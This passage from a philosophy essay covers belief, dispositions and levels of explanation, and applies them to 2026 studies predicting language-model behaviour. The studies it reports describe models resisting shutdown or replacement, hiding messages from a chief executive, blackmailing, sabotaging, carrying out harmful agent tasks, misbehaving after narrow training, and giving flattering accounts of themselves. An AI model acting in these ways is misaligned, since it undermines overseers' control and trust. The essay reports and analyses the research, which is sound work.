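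Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main example of change is a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did a long, pointless task, and the experimenters then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by *dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who had lied for a dollar knew they had little excuse for lying, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

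These findings are a good reason to think that beliefs do more than summarise behaviour, although psychologists have disputed how robust some of the effects are. It is less clear that the findings support the idea that beliefs are stored, because one can state the principle about conflicting beliefs without saying how people store them. Schwitzgebel also allows that stored representations may explain our dispositions, and denies only that having them is what makes someone a believer.

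### What each account predicts about Geraldine

Both sides discuss another of Schwitzgebel's examples. Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies this to her friends and deplores the parenting of one friend whose daughter takes drugs. But she feels suspicious when Adam comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes. Suppose Adam's school asks her to help decide how to punish another pupil, who was caught with marijuana. She has never done anything like this before.

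Schwitzgebel would describe her as between believing and not believing that Adam smokes, which fits the familiar pattern of self-deception. From this we can predict that she will deny any such trouble at home if another parent asks, and that she may feel uneasy. We might also guess that she will be severe, because she was severe about her friend.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that she has stored both "my son smokes" and "my son doesn't smoke". They attribute her harshness about her friend to dissonance. A reminder of teenagers and drugs activates both beliefs, and she relieves the resulting discomfort by judging someone else. The same should happen at the school. Their account also seems to imply that she would be less severe if the pupil had cheated in an exam, since that wouldn't bring the two beliefs into conflict. It therefore gives a reason to expect more severity in one new case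 than in another, whereas Schwitzgebel's account gives only a resemblance to her past behaviour.

But the prediction is loose, because people can relieve dissonance in several ways. Geraldine might do it by deciding that marijuana is harmless and letting the pupil off. If psychologists recorded the behaviour of enough people like her, Schwitzgebel could also add severity to the pattern of self-deception and predict severity without assuming that anything is stored.

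Predictions about speed depend more directly on storage. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect people to confirm that there are eight planets faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127, if they have stored the first belief and must infer the second. Schwitzgebel doubts that researchers could separate this difference from the time it takes to understand the words. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also warn that response times alone won't establish what is stored, since someone may need longer to recall an old password than to work out a fact she has never considered.

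A card-sorting experiment provides clearer evidence. People who had to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who had to pick out the cards that were not diamonds and not hearts. Both groups were making the same pile, so a description of the task by its correct results would not have predicted the difference. How people represented the task apparently affected how well they did it.

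### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett defended predicting a system's behaviour from its beliefs without assuming anything about what is inside it. He distinguished three ways to predict a system. In the *physical stance*, we work out what it will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as most of us do with a computer. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purposes, and then predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants. According to *Dennett’s Ark*, a review of one of his books in the London Review of Books, Dennett sometimes extended this stance even to thermostats and justified it by the success of its predictions.

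Attributing a disposition to a chess program can help us predict its moves in new positions. After twenty moves, the board may be in a position that has never occurred before, so no record of the program's past moves covers it. We can still assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) remarks that this approach can usually rule out only about 90% of the legal moves. If there are 30 legal moves, that leaves about three, which is much better than guessing among all 30.

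The stance works less well for predicting mistakes. If the program mishandles one rare kind of pawn capture, we could not work this out by asking what a rational player would do. We would need to have seen the fault or know about the program's design.

### When is a pattern real?

Critics asked whether Dennett thought that beliefs existed or were only a convenient fiction. He answered with the example of pictures made of 900 black or white dots. The simplest way to send someone such a picture is to give the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. But some of Dennett's pictures contain a "bar code" of five black bars, with some dots changed at random. For these we can send the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the full list of dots.

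Suppose it takes 100 bits to state the rule and 10 bits to identify each exception. If 1% of the dots are wrong, there are 9 exceptions, and the whole description takes 190 bits. If 25% are wrong, listing them one by one would take too many bits, but an efficient code can describe them in about 730, for a total of about 830, which is still less than 900. If half the dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take about 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing and no pattern is left.

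Dennett thought beliefs are real in the same way. When we describe what someone believes and wants, we capture much of her behaviour in a few words, though with some exceptions. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how strong a form of realism this is and proposes a stricter test. On his test, a physical system clearly has a pattern only if a short program could translate its states into that pattern.

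Robert Nozick objected that beings much cleverer than us would not need to attribute beliefs to people. Aliens who could calculate the path of every particle in a person's body could predict everything she did from the physical stance, so her beliefs would seem to be only a shortcut for less able observers. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* describes Dennett's reply that the aliens would miss something real. When a stockbroker places an order for shares, the aliens could predict each movement of her fingers and vocal cords, but they would not see that she could have placed the order in countless other ways, such as by telephone or by letter, with the same effect on the market.

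This answers Nozick well because it shows that the pattern supports claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. Another objection is a bigger problem for prediction. Dennett described each picture as a window on a much larger world of data. A short description of the dots inside the window doesn't guarantee anything about those outside, just as twelve tests of the lamp did not establish the results of the other four. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor located the pattern in the brain, in structures like the sentences of a language. If Fodor is right, we need to know about those structures to know whether the pattern will continue.

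Dennett denied that the brain had to contain something matching each of our beliefs. He thought the intentional stance works on people because evolution has designed us to believe mostly what we ought to believe and to want what is good for us. He admitted that this does not explain how the brain does it. He also accepted that two people might ascribe different beliefs to someone, predict her behaviour about equally well, and disagree about what she would do next, with no deeper fact about which of them was right.

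His appeal to evolution gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue, but mainly in settings like those in which the behaviour evolved. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, leave their nests at night and head for the sea. We could predict this on beach after beach by assuming that they want to reach the water and know where it is. But on a beach with street lamps behind it, many crawl inland, because they steer towards the brightest part of the horizon. Someone who had noticed that the hatchlings were sensitive to light could have predicted this without knowing anything about their brains.

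## Predicting language models from behaviour and traits

Observers could tell that hatchlings were following the light only by seeing them on beaches with street lamps behind them. Researchers can test rival predictions about language models more easily, because they can put one model into thousands of new situations and record what it does. In several 2026 studies, they used a model's past behaviour, its descriptions of itself, or a trait such as a belief to predict what it would do next.

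A correct prediction based on a trait is not always evidence that the model has that trait. Suppose someone calls a model timid and predicts that it will back down when a user wrongly insists it has made a mistake. If nearly every model backs down in that situation, we could have predicted this without knowing anything about this particular model. So we need to compare each trait-based prediction with the best one we could make from a plain regularity, such as what other models do.

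### From answers to actions

An easy way to assess a model's traits is to describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. TrustLLM, a set of such questions, includes one in which the model is babysitting and can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and follow the parents' instructions. Researchers often treat the share of good answers as a measure of the model's safety or ethics.

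Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's questionnaire answers are poor evidence of how agents behave. An *agent* is a language model inside a *scaffold*, which is software that feeds it information, carries out the commands it writes and often stores notes for later. To infer an agent's conduct from a questionnaire, we have to assume that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to another.

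They focus on the first assumption and give an example. In a questionnaire, a model might read that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then be asked whether it would. An agent in that position would receive a stream of office messages, with the replacement mentioned in one cheerful email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. It would have to notice the email and work out what it could do without being given a list of options. It would also act in many small steps and respond to the results, while the scaffold prompted it to plan and reminded it of earlier events.

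Their most direct evidence comes from experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out when working as agents. In another experiment, after researchers trained a misaligned model further on people's preferences between answers, it behaved well in conversation but not as an agent. Some of their other evidence is about ability. For example, one simple scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds can affect what a model is able to do, but not that they make its conduct harder to predict.

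Models' answers may still help predict their conduct despite the direct evidence. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests in conversation and 50% as an agent, while another refuses 80% and 30%. Someone who saw only the conversations would overestimate how safe both models are as agents, but would correctly identify the safer one. Researchers have to compare answers with conduct across many models or situations to find out whether answers are useful in this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

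### What models predict about themselves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and compared the predictions with measurements. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three of the most advanced ones, running each advanced model both with and without reasoning before it answered. The nine evaluations covered behaviour such as discrimination, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking rules while working as an agent.

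Each evaluation had many conditions. In the evaluation of backing down, each condition was an exam subject, and the measured rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
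|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, from its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A separate model's prediction, from the same record | +0.28 |
| Its prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | +0.28 |
| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | +0.35 |
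| The average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

The method in the last row relies on a plain regularity. It uses no information about the model being predicted, yet on average it did better than every method that relied on asking.

Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did, partly because an average of many answers contains less noise than a single answer. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar checked each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers fitted the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25, so they contained almost nothing specific to the model that gave them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. Models also gave flattering answers. Where a high rate of a behaviour would be harmful, they predicted rates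 for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

Other models' behaviour was a much better guide in some evaluations than in others. It correlated at +0.83 with how well a model did in different exam subjects, but at −0.09 with its conduct in one of two tests of whether agents keep to a policy. To estimate how much of the variation is specific to one model, Blandfort and Pawar used the formula

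share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation with other models' average behaviour and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, for example, the share is about 0.44. It was about 0.04 for exam subjects, so someone who wants to know which subjects a model will find hard needs to know little about that model. It reached about 0.97 for the agents' conduct, which leaves plenty of room for a trait to improve on the general pattern. But asking the models did not reveal such a trait. Even when they saw the exact questions, their predictions in the two policy tests correlated with their behaviour at only +0.11 and +0.22. In those tests the models saw only the opening of a long task, so the predictions may have failed partly because long tasks are hard to forecast.

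Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

### Changing one feature of a situation at a time

Another approach is to find out which features of a situation affect what a model does. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, give an example of why this might help. Suppose a new model interferes with attempts to shut it down less often than older models did. It may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or a weaker tendency to interfere with any process that people have set up. These two traits lead to different predictions about how the model would respond to a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown, and we can't tell which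 is right from a count of past interference. We could learn more by comparing how often the model interferes when this can change the outcome and when it can't.

They built 11 simulated environments in which a model had a chance to do something that people would disapprove of, which they call *unsanctioned behaviour*. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the AI. They varied 12 features of each environment, with a few exceptions. Six were "strategic", meaning that they should matter to an agent that is pursuing goals, such as whether someone planned to replace the AI. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted the equation

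P(unsanctioned behaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))

where b is a starting level and each c is the effect of one feature. An increase in any c multiplies the odds. If a feature doubles the odds, it raises a rate of 5% to almost 10%, and a rate of 50% to 67%.

The features with the largest effects included giving the AI a goal and having that goal conflict with what people wanted. In 92% of the cases where either feature had a clear effect on one model in one environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. Whether the action would achieve anything made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences, though the likely consequences were described less prominently than the conflicts.

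The evidence for a sensitivity to goal conflict is good, because the experimenters varied the conflict independently and saw similar effects in many models and environments. But "unsanctioned behaviour increases when goals conflict" is also a regularity, and it leaves open what the models were trying to do. In one environment, a user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's recent Claude models almost always sent it unless there was a goal conflict. In the transcripts where they didn't send it, they had often asked the user for clarification, which may have been a sensible response to the conflict.

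The equation is also of limited use in a new environment, because Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a separate b for each model in each environment when they combined their data. We could use it to predict that a conflict will roughly double the odds in a new environment, but not whether the rate will go from 1% to 2% or from 30% to 46%. Some effects also varied by developer. Irrelevant text, for example, increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models but reduced it in Meta's.

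Järviniemi and colleagues give several more reasons why their results might not transfer to ordinary use. They saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour at first, so they adjusted the environments until it appeared. Some models showed signs of knowing they were in a test, and many of the unsanctioned actions were fairly mild. They also did not give an explicit account of the models' beliefs or aims, which they think researchers will need to settle whether such behaviour is strategic.

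### Twelve decisions from one belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a simpler mental state, the degree of belief that something is true. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment had produced the higher average result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked three questions about likelihood and thirteen about what to do, such as whether to screen the patient.

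Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In the first question of each medical set, the model was instructed to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 1/(r + 1). In the second, it had to decide whether to screen given that missing a case was r times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, it was offered a bet that won r points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the average gain from the bet is rp − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). So someone who maximises average gains will make the same choice in all three.

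Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, which give thresholds of about 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 15% that a patient has the disease. If it follows the instructions, we can predict all twelve of its decisions from that number. It will recommend screening at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 20% or 33%, accept the bets that pay 19 or 9 points but decline those that pay 4 or 2, and treat the costs in the same way.

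Real models are less exact, so Smolin and Wilder assumed only that the chance of acting rises with the degree of belief z:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where β is positive. They estimated z from some of a model's answers about a case and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions were much worse for less capable models. Estimating two numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference.

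The 60% to 90% figure comes from a comparison with guessing the average answer to each question, which is a weak baseline. If a model has just answered that a patient very probably has kidney disease, we don't need a theory of belief to expect it to recommend screening. Other models' decisions about the same patient would be a tougher baseline, since most capable models may agree that a patient with obvious risk factors should be screened.

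Another of their tests supports the belief description more strongly. They left out one of the three kinds of question, such as the bets, and also a whole domain, then predicted the missing decisions from a formula fitted to the rest. For the most capable models, this still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. The belief description lets us predict answers to a new kind of question because it specifies what a bet at certain odds has in common with a threshold. We could not make that prediction from only a record of which answers to the old questions went together.

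This doesn't show that the models store beliefs, as representationalists think people do. In the best models, the answer that gave a numerical probability had, by itself, more than 90% of the predictive value of all the answers together. So we could also state the result as the regularity that these models tend to act when the probability they report is above the threshold the question implies. Either way, someone had to work out the thresholds by treating the model as if it had a belief and acted on it.

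It also matters whether we attribute a belief to a model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A belief inferred from one conversation is therefore a less reliable guide to what the same model will do in another.

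These results are compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' reports about themselves were nearly useless, because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. Smolin and Wilder asked models about a patient and then about decisions concerning that same patient, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate how often they behave in a certain way, which is a fact about many conversations.

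### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often retrain their models, so it would be useful if they could predict the results from traits. The most studied case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to bad behaviour on unrelated questions.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that, in the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code when nobody had asked for it went on to give malicious advice and act deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not, nor did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. The regularity "training on insecure code makes a model misbehave" is therefore wrong. The teaching examples suggested a helpful author rather than a malicious one. The difference in behaviour is some evidence that the first group of models had picked up something like a general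 trait.

Similar results from training on different subjects also suggest a common trait. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, one trained on medical examples, one on financial examples and one on sports examples. Each version answered 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times each, and 27%, 35% and 27% of the answers were misaligned, respectively.

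But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that some models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment misbehaved in very different ways. Calling a model "misaligned" therefore lets us predict that it will behave worse in some way, but often not in which way. The experimenters trained eight models separately on each of 13 datasets, then used 3,202 questions to measure eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination, hostility to humans and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). They left out questions on the subject of the training. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in bad behaviour. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

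General tests can also miss the effect. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), earlier experimenters diluted the harmful examples with good ones, or trained the model on good examples afterwards. The models then did well on general tests but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the original training. We could say that the models had a general disposition to misbehave, which the good examples masked in most settings as packing masks the fragility of a glass, or that they had a narrower disposition to misbehave on that kind of prompt. The general tests could not have revealed either disposition.

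### The rubber duck

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created models with a hidden disposition whose source they knew. They trained a model on a mix of ordinary web text and 1,000 documents they had generated about Ducky, a fictitious character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends. In later tests, the model never discouraged friendships.

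They then trained it on 1,000 questions with answers that explained science in the style of a rubber duck. None was meant to teach anything about friendship, but the model now also encouraged users to let their friendships lapse. A model that had the second round of training without the documents did not do this. Across three characters and two models, the behaviour that the second round didn't target appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, and never in the controls.

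The effect was quite specific. Another character was interested in quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. When the second round taught the model an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead, it announced a plan of conquest in at most 10% of its answers.

The effect could also occur indirectly. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After training in the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to questions on that topic, although no document had described the duck style and whisky together.

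Before the second round, the models with and without the documents both scored zero for discouraging friendships, but the same examples then changed them in different ways. Nobody could have predicted this from the scores, but someone who knew about the documents could have. A tester might also have found it by chance, because instructing the model to talk like a rubber duck made it discourage friendships in 45% of its answers.

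Hahm and colleagues started from the idea that a model learns about a character, and that training it in one of the character's traits brings out the others. The whisky result fits this idea less well, because no single character had both the duck style and the taste for whisky. It may be simpler to say that the model learned links between behaviours. Or we could state only a regularity about training: if documents describe two behaviours together, teaching one later tends to bring out the other. We would have expected the friendship result on all three accounts, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

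### Examples and reasons

Anthropic's researchers have tried to train models to behave well even in new settings. In a set of fictional tests, a Claude model working as an agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training a model not to do these things.

Training the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also contained thoughtful discussion of the ethics, misconduct fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

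They then trained the model on conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These were much less like the tests, because the assistant had nothing at stake and took no action. But the model improved as much as it had with the best of the earlier material, using about 1/28 as much text. It also did better in a separate automated check for other kinds of misconduct, whereas training on cases like the tests had not reduced that misconduct.

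If training carried over only to similar cases, training on the advice should have helped less than training on the temptations. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model learned principles it could apply in both settings. This is plausible, but the improvement did not come from the subject of the conversations alone. Before the training, Claude had rewritten the advice to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the experimenters left out this step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no special training. Both successful datasets contained careful ethical reasoning.

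Developers have some reason to expect good explanations to carry over further than examples of good behaviour alone. This regularity is useful, but it doesn't show how far the effect will reach. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in tests that resembled the documents, but this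 effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs.

The two companies used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why their results differed. One possible reason is that the later training in Anthropic's experiment also rewarded harmless behaviour, which would have helped preserve the improvement. If so, we can't predict how long a trait will last without knowing what training comes next.

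### Good conduct with different causes

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like those in the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. It did not train Claude Opus 4.5 on such cases, and that model's rate was zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training cases. The blackmail results alone gave almost no reason to expect this difference. The training on test-like cases may not fully explain it, since the two models differ in other ways too.

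Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, uses Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person, whose desires agree with her judgement, and a continent one, who does the right thing while wanting to do something else. They may act the same way on a given occasion, but they differ in their *hexis*, a stable disposition to feel and act in certain ways. Zare argues that good answers in a test likewise don't identify the disposition that produced them. A model may be responding to the value the test is about, responding to signs that someone is testing it, or giving the kind of answer that has pleased evaluators before.

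This is the underdetermination argument again, but Zare also proposes an experiment to separate some of these possibilities. Researchers would push a system away from its normal state, keep it there for a while, then stop and see whether it returned to good conduct in situations that didn't repeat the original instructions or rewards. They would repeat this with a second system that had behaved just as well in ordinary tests for a different reason, such as following an instruction in its prompt. If both recovered equally well, the experiment would not have distinguished them.

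If only the first recovered, we would have some reason to expect it to keep behaving well after similar disturbances. But we would still be inferring from disturbances the researchers had tried to others they had not. Zare also points out that a bad disposition can be as stable as a good one, so the researchers would have to judge separately whether the behaviour the system returned to was good.

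## When an explanation must cite a higher-level property

A trait and a plain regularity fit the results of several of the language-model experiments about equally well. Many philosophers think that in other cases we have no such choice, because a good explanation must cite a *higher-level property*. Such a property, like being square or being money, belongs to a thing as a whole and does not depend on the exact arrangement of its smallest parts. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, report that the view that the best explanation need not be at the level of fundamental physics has gradually become orthodox. Philosophers still disagree about why, and their reasons give different conditions for when an explanation needs a higher-level property.

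The conditions matter for prediction because systems with very different parts can share a higher-level property. If that property explains what one system did, we might hope to use it to predict what another, unobserved system will do.

### Putnam's peg

Hilary Putnam imagined a board with two holes, a square one an inch across and a round one an inch in diameter. A solid cubical peg with sides of 15/16 inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. To explain this, a physicist might take the positions and velocities of the peg's roughly 10²⁴ atoms and those of the board's atoms, and calculate every path the peg could take. Or she might use geometry, given that the peg and the board are rigid. The peg is about 0.94 inches wide, so it fits the square hole. But each face measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole.

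According to *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective* (Ross 2020), Putnam thought that lower-level details explain why a peg gets stuck terribly, if at all, because they conceal what similar cases have in common. A steel peg of the same size would get stuck just as an oak one does. On his view, an explanation must cite the higher-level property if any arrangement of the parts that preserved that property would have produced the same outcome.

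The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that added detail never makes an explanation worse. An account of the atoms may give more detail than Putnam wants, but other people may want it, and Sober thought the choice between the atomic and higher-level explanations was a matter of taste.

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley follows Hempel and Oppenheim in separating the particular facts (the *base*) from the conditional that connects them to the outcome (the *link*). He thinks both should be as informative as possible. Adding detail to the base makes it more informative, but adding detail to the "if" part of the link makes the link less informative, because it then applies to fewer cases. Suppose a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, and anyone else's cough would have annoyed him too. The most informative explanation has "Bob coughed" as its base and "if anyone coughs,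 the conductor is annoyed" as its link.

We can treat the peg in the same way. The base may include any number of facts about atoms, but the link should be general, such as "a rigid cube with sides of 15/16 inch does not go through a round hole an inch across". This allows the detail Sober wants and keeps the geometry Putnam wants. We also need the general link to predict whether a steel cube will go through the hole, because the positions of the atoms in the oak cube don't help with that.

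Bradley is neutral about whether a link should use a higher-level term or a long list of lower-level alternatives. For the peg, the list would have to include every arrangement of atoms that makes a rigid cube of the right size. Nobody could write it out, and the only practical way to tell whether a new peg belonged on it would be to measure the peg.

The atoms still matter in one respect, because they have to keep the peg rigid. A foam cube would squeeze through the round hole, and so would an ice cube that had melted a little. Rigidity is part of the geometrical explanation, so we know to check for it before applying the explanation to a peg made of a new material.

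### Money and smoking

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that some laws need higher-level properties because the things they cover have no useful physical description in common. His main example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. For example, if two coins have the same face value, people tend to spend the one with less silver and keep the other. The law covers monetary exchanges in general, and people can pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or cheques. A physical description of every monetary exchange would be an enormous list of alternatives, including forms of money that nobody has invented yet.

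This is another example of multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial.

Fodor used multiple realisation to argue that sciences such as economics and psychology do not reduce to physics. He wrote a law of one of these sciences as S₁ → S₂, meaning that situations of one kind bring about situations of another. To reduce it to physics in the strict sense, we would need a physical kind that matches S₁ as a matter of law, another that matches S₂, and a physical law connecting them. If S₁ has many different realisers, we have only a list:

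S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ

Each item on the list may lead, by its own physical law, to some realiser of S₂. But Fodor denied that joining these laws with "or" produces another law. He accepted as laws that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates and that friction causes heat, but he did not think it was a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat.

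Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but he thought physics has no kind that groups payments together. So an explanation needs a higher-level property if it has to cover many cases that physics would classify separately. But the cases need more than just something in common. Fodor notes that many things have at some time been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, and that no science has any use for that property.

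Sober replied with the example of smoking. To find out why smoking causes cancer, scientists look for the carcinogens in the smoke, which do the damage. If different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, each one still explains the cancers it causes.

Ross thinks this is a good answer, but to a different question from the one Putnam and Fodor were asking. They accepted that lower-level details can account for a single case, and were concerned with types of event. Suppose there are three carcinogens and each cigarette contains just one of them. If each causes a third of smokers' lung cancers, then citing any one of them leaves two-thirds of the cases unexplained, whereas citing smoking covers them all. Ross argues that how many instances of an effect a factor controls is an objective matter, so there is an objective reason to prefer citing smoking here. She thinks a lower-level explanation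 can still be better, as it would be if one chemical caused nearly all the cancers.

Fodor's account also explains why laws about higher-level properties have exceptions. If some realiser of S₁ does not lead to any realiser of S₂, then S₁ → S₂ fails in that case, even though no physical law does. For example, a driver who wants to stop and knows where the brake is will normally press it, but a human driver may fail to because of a cramp, and a robot driver because of a loose wire. We couldn't have worked out either exception from the psychological generalisation. For a system built in a new way, we may not even know what kinds of exception to look for.

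### Making sure that something does the work

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit wanted to explain how a higher-level property could matter if lower-level properties do all the causing. One of their examples is a sealed glass flask that cracks when the water inside it boils.

On their account, the glass cracks because a molecule hits it hard enough. They call this molecule's momentum *causally efficacious* because it produces the crack. The boiling consists in the motion of all the molecules together, so it neither set this molecule moving beforehand nor adds a push of its own. But when water boils in a sealed flask, some molecule is almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. If this one had missed, another would have done the same. So the boiling is *causally relevant* to the crack without being efficacious, because it ensures that an efficacious property is present.

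Jackson and Pettit call this a *program explanation*, by analogy with a computer. The electrical events in the circuits produce the output, but the program ensures that events of the right kind occur.

Suppose each impact has a one-in-a-million chance of being hard enough to crack the glass, independently of the others. After ten million impacts, the chance that none has been hard enough is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who knows only that the water is boiling can therefore predict that the glass will crack, while someone who knows only what one molecule is doing cannot predict much, unless that molecule happens to be the one that breaks the glass. Bradley objects that this comparison is unfair, because an account of one molecule leaves out the others, and a full account of all of them would be at least as informative as "the water was boiling". He is right, but a person with a second flask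 has no such account and can easily see whether the water is boiling.

On this view, we need the higher-level property to explain why an effect of this kind was bound to happen, and not only what brought it about.

Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that the account works for only some of the properties Fodor had in mind. In their view, program explanation accounts for the independence of explanations that cite *higher-level* properties, but not the independence of most explanations that cite *higher-order* ones. As philosophers usually draw this distinction, the boiling is higher-level because it belongs to the water as a whole and depends on what its molecules do. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that meets a certain description. The "dormitive virtue" of opium, for example, is the property of having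 some property that sends people to sleep.

This is a serious limitation, because many functionalists think that pains and beliefs are higher-order properties. Opium's dormitive virtue ensures that opium contains something that causes sleep, but only because of how we defined "dormitive virtue". We learn nothing about which other substances will cause sleep.

An explanation also needs more than a property that ensures a cause is present. Boiling water in a flask with a blue label ensures energetic molecules just as well as boiling water in a plain one, but the label has nothing to do with the crack. We need some way to exclude such irrelevant details.

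### Just enough for the effect

Stephen Yablo suggested in 1992 that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means specific enough to bring it about and no more specific than that. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and only at red things sees a scarlet card and pecks. "The card was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, while "the card was coloured" is not specific enough, because the pigeon would have ignored a green one. So the explanation should cite the fact that the card was red.

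Woodward adapted this idea to interventionism, requiring that each change in the cause go with a change in the effect and that the explanation specify when the alternative effects would occur. This seems to favour both higher-level properties and prediction. We can predict a peck at crimson if we know that red was what mattered, but not if we know only what happened with scarlet.

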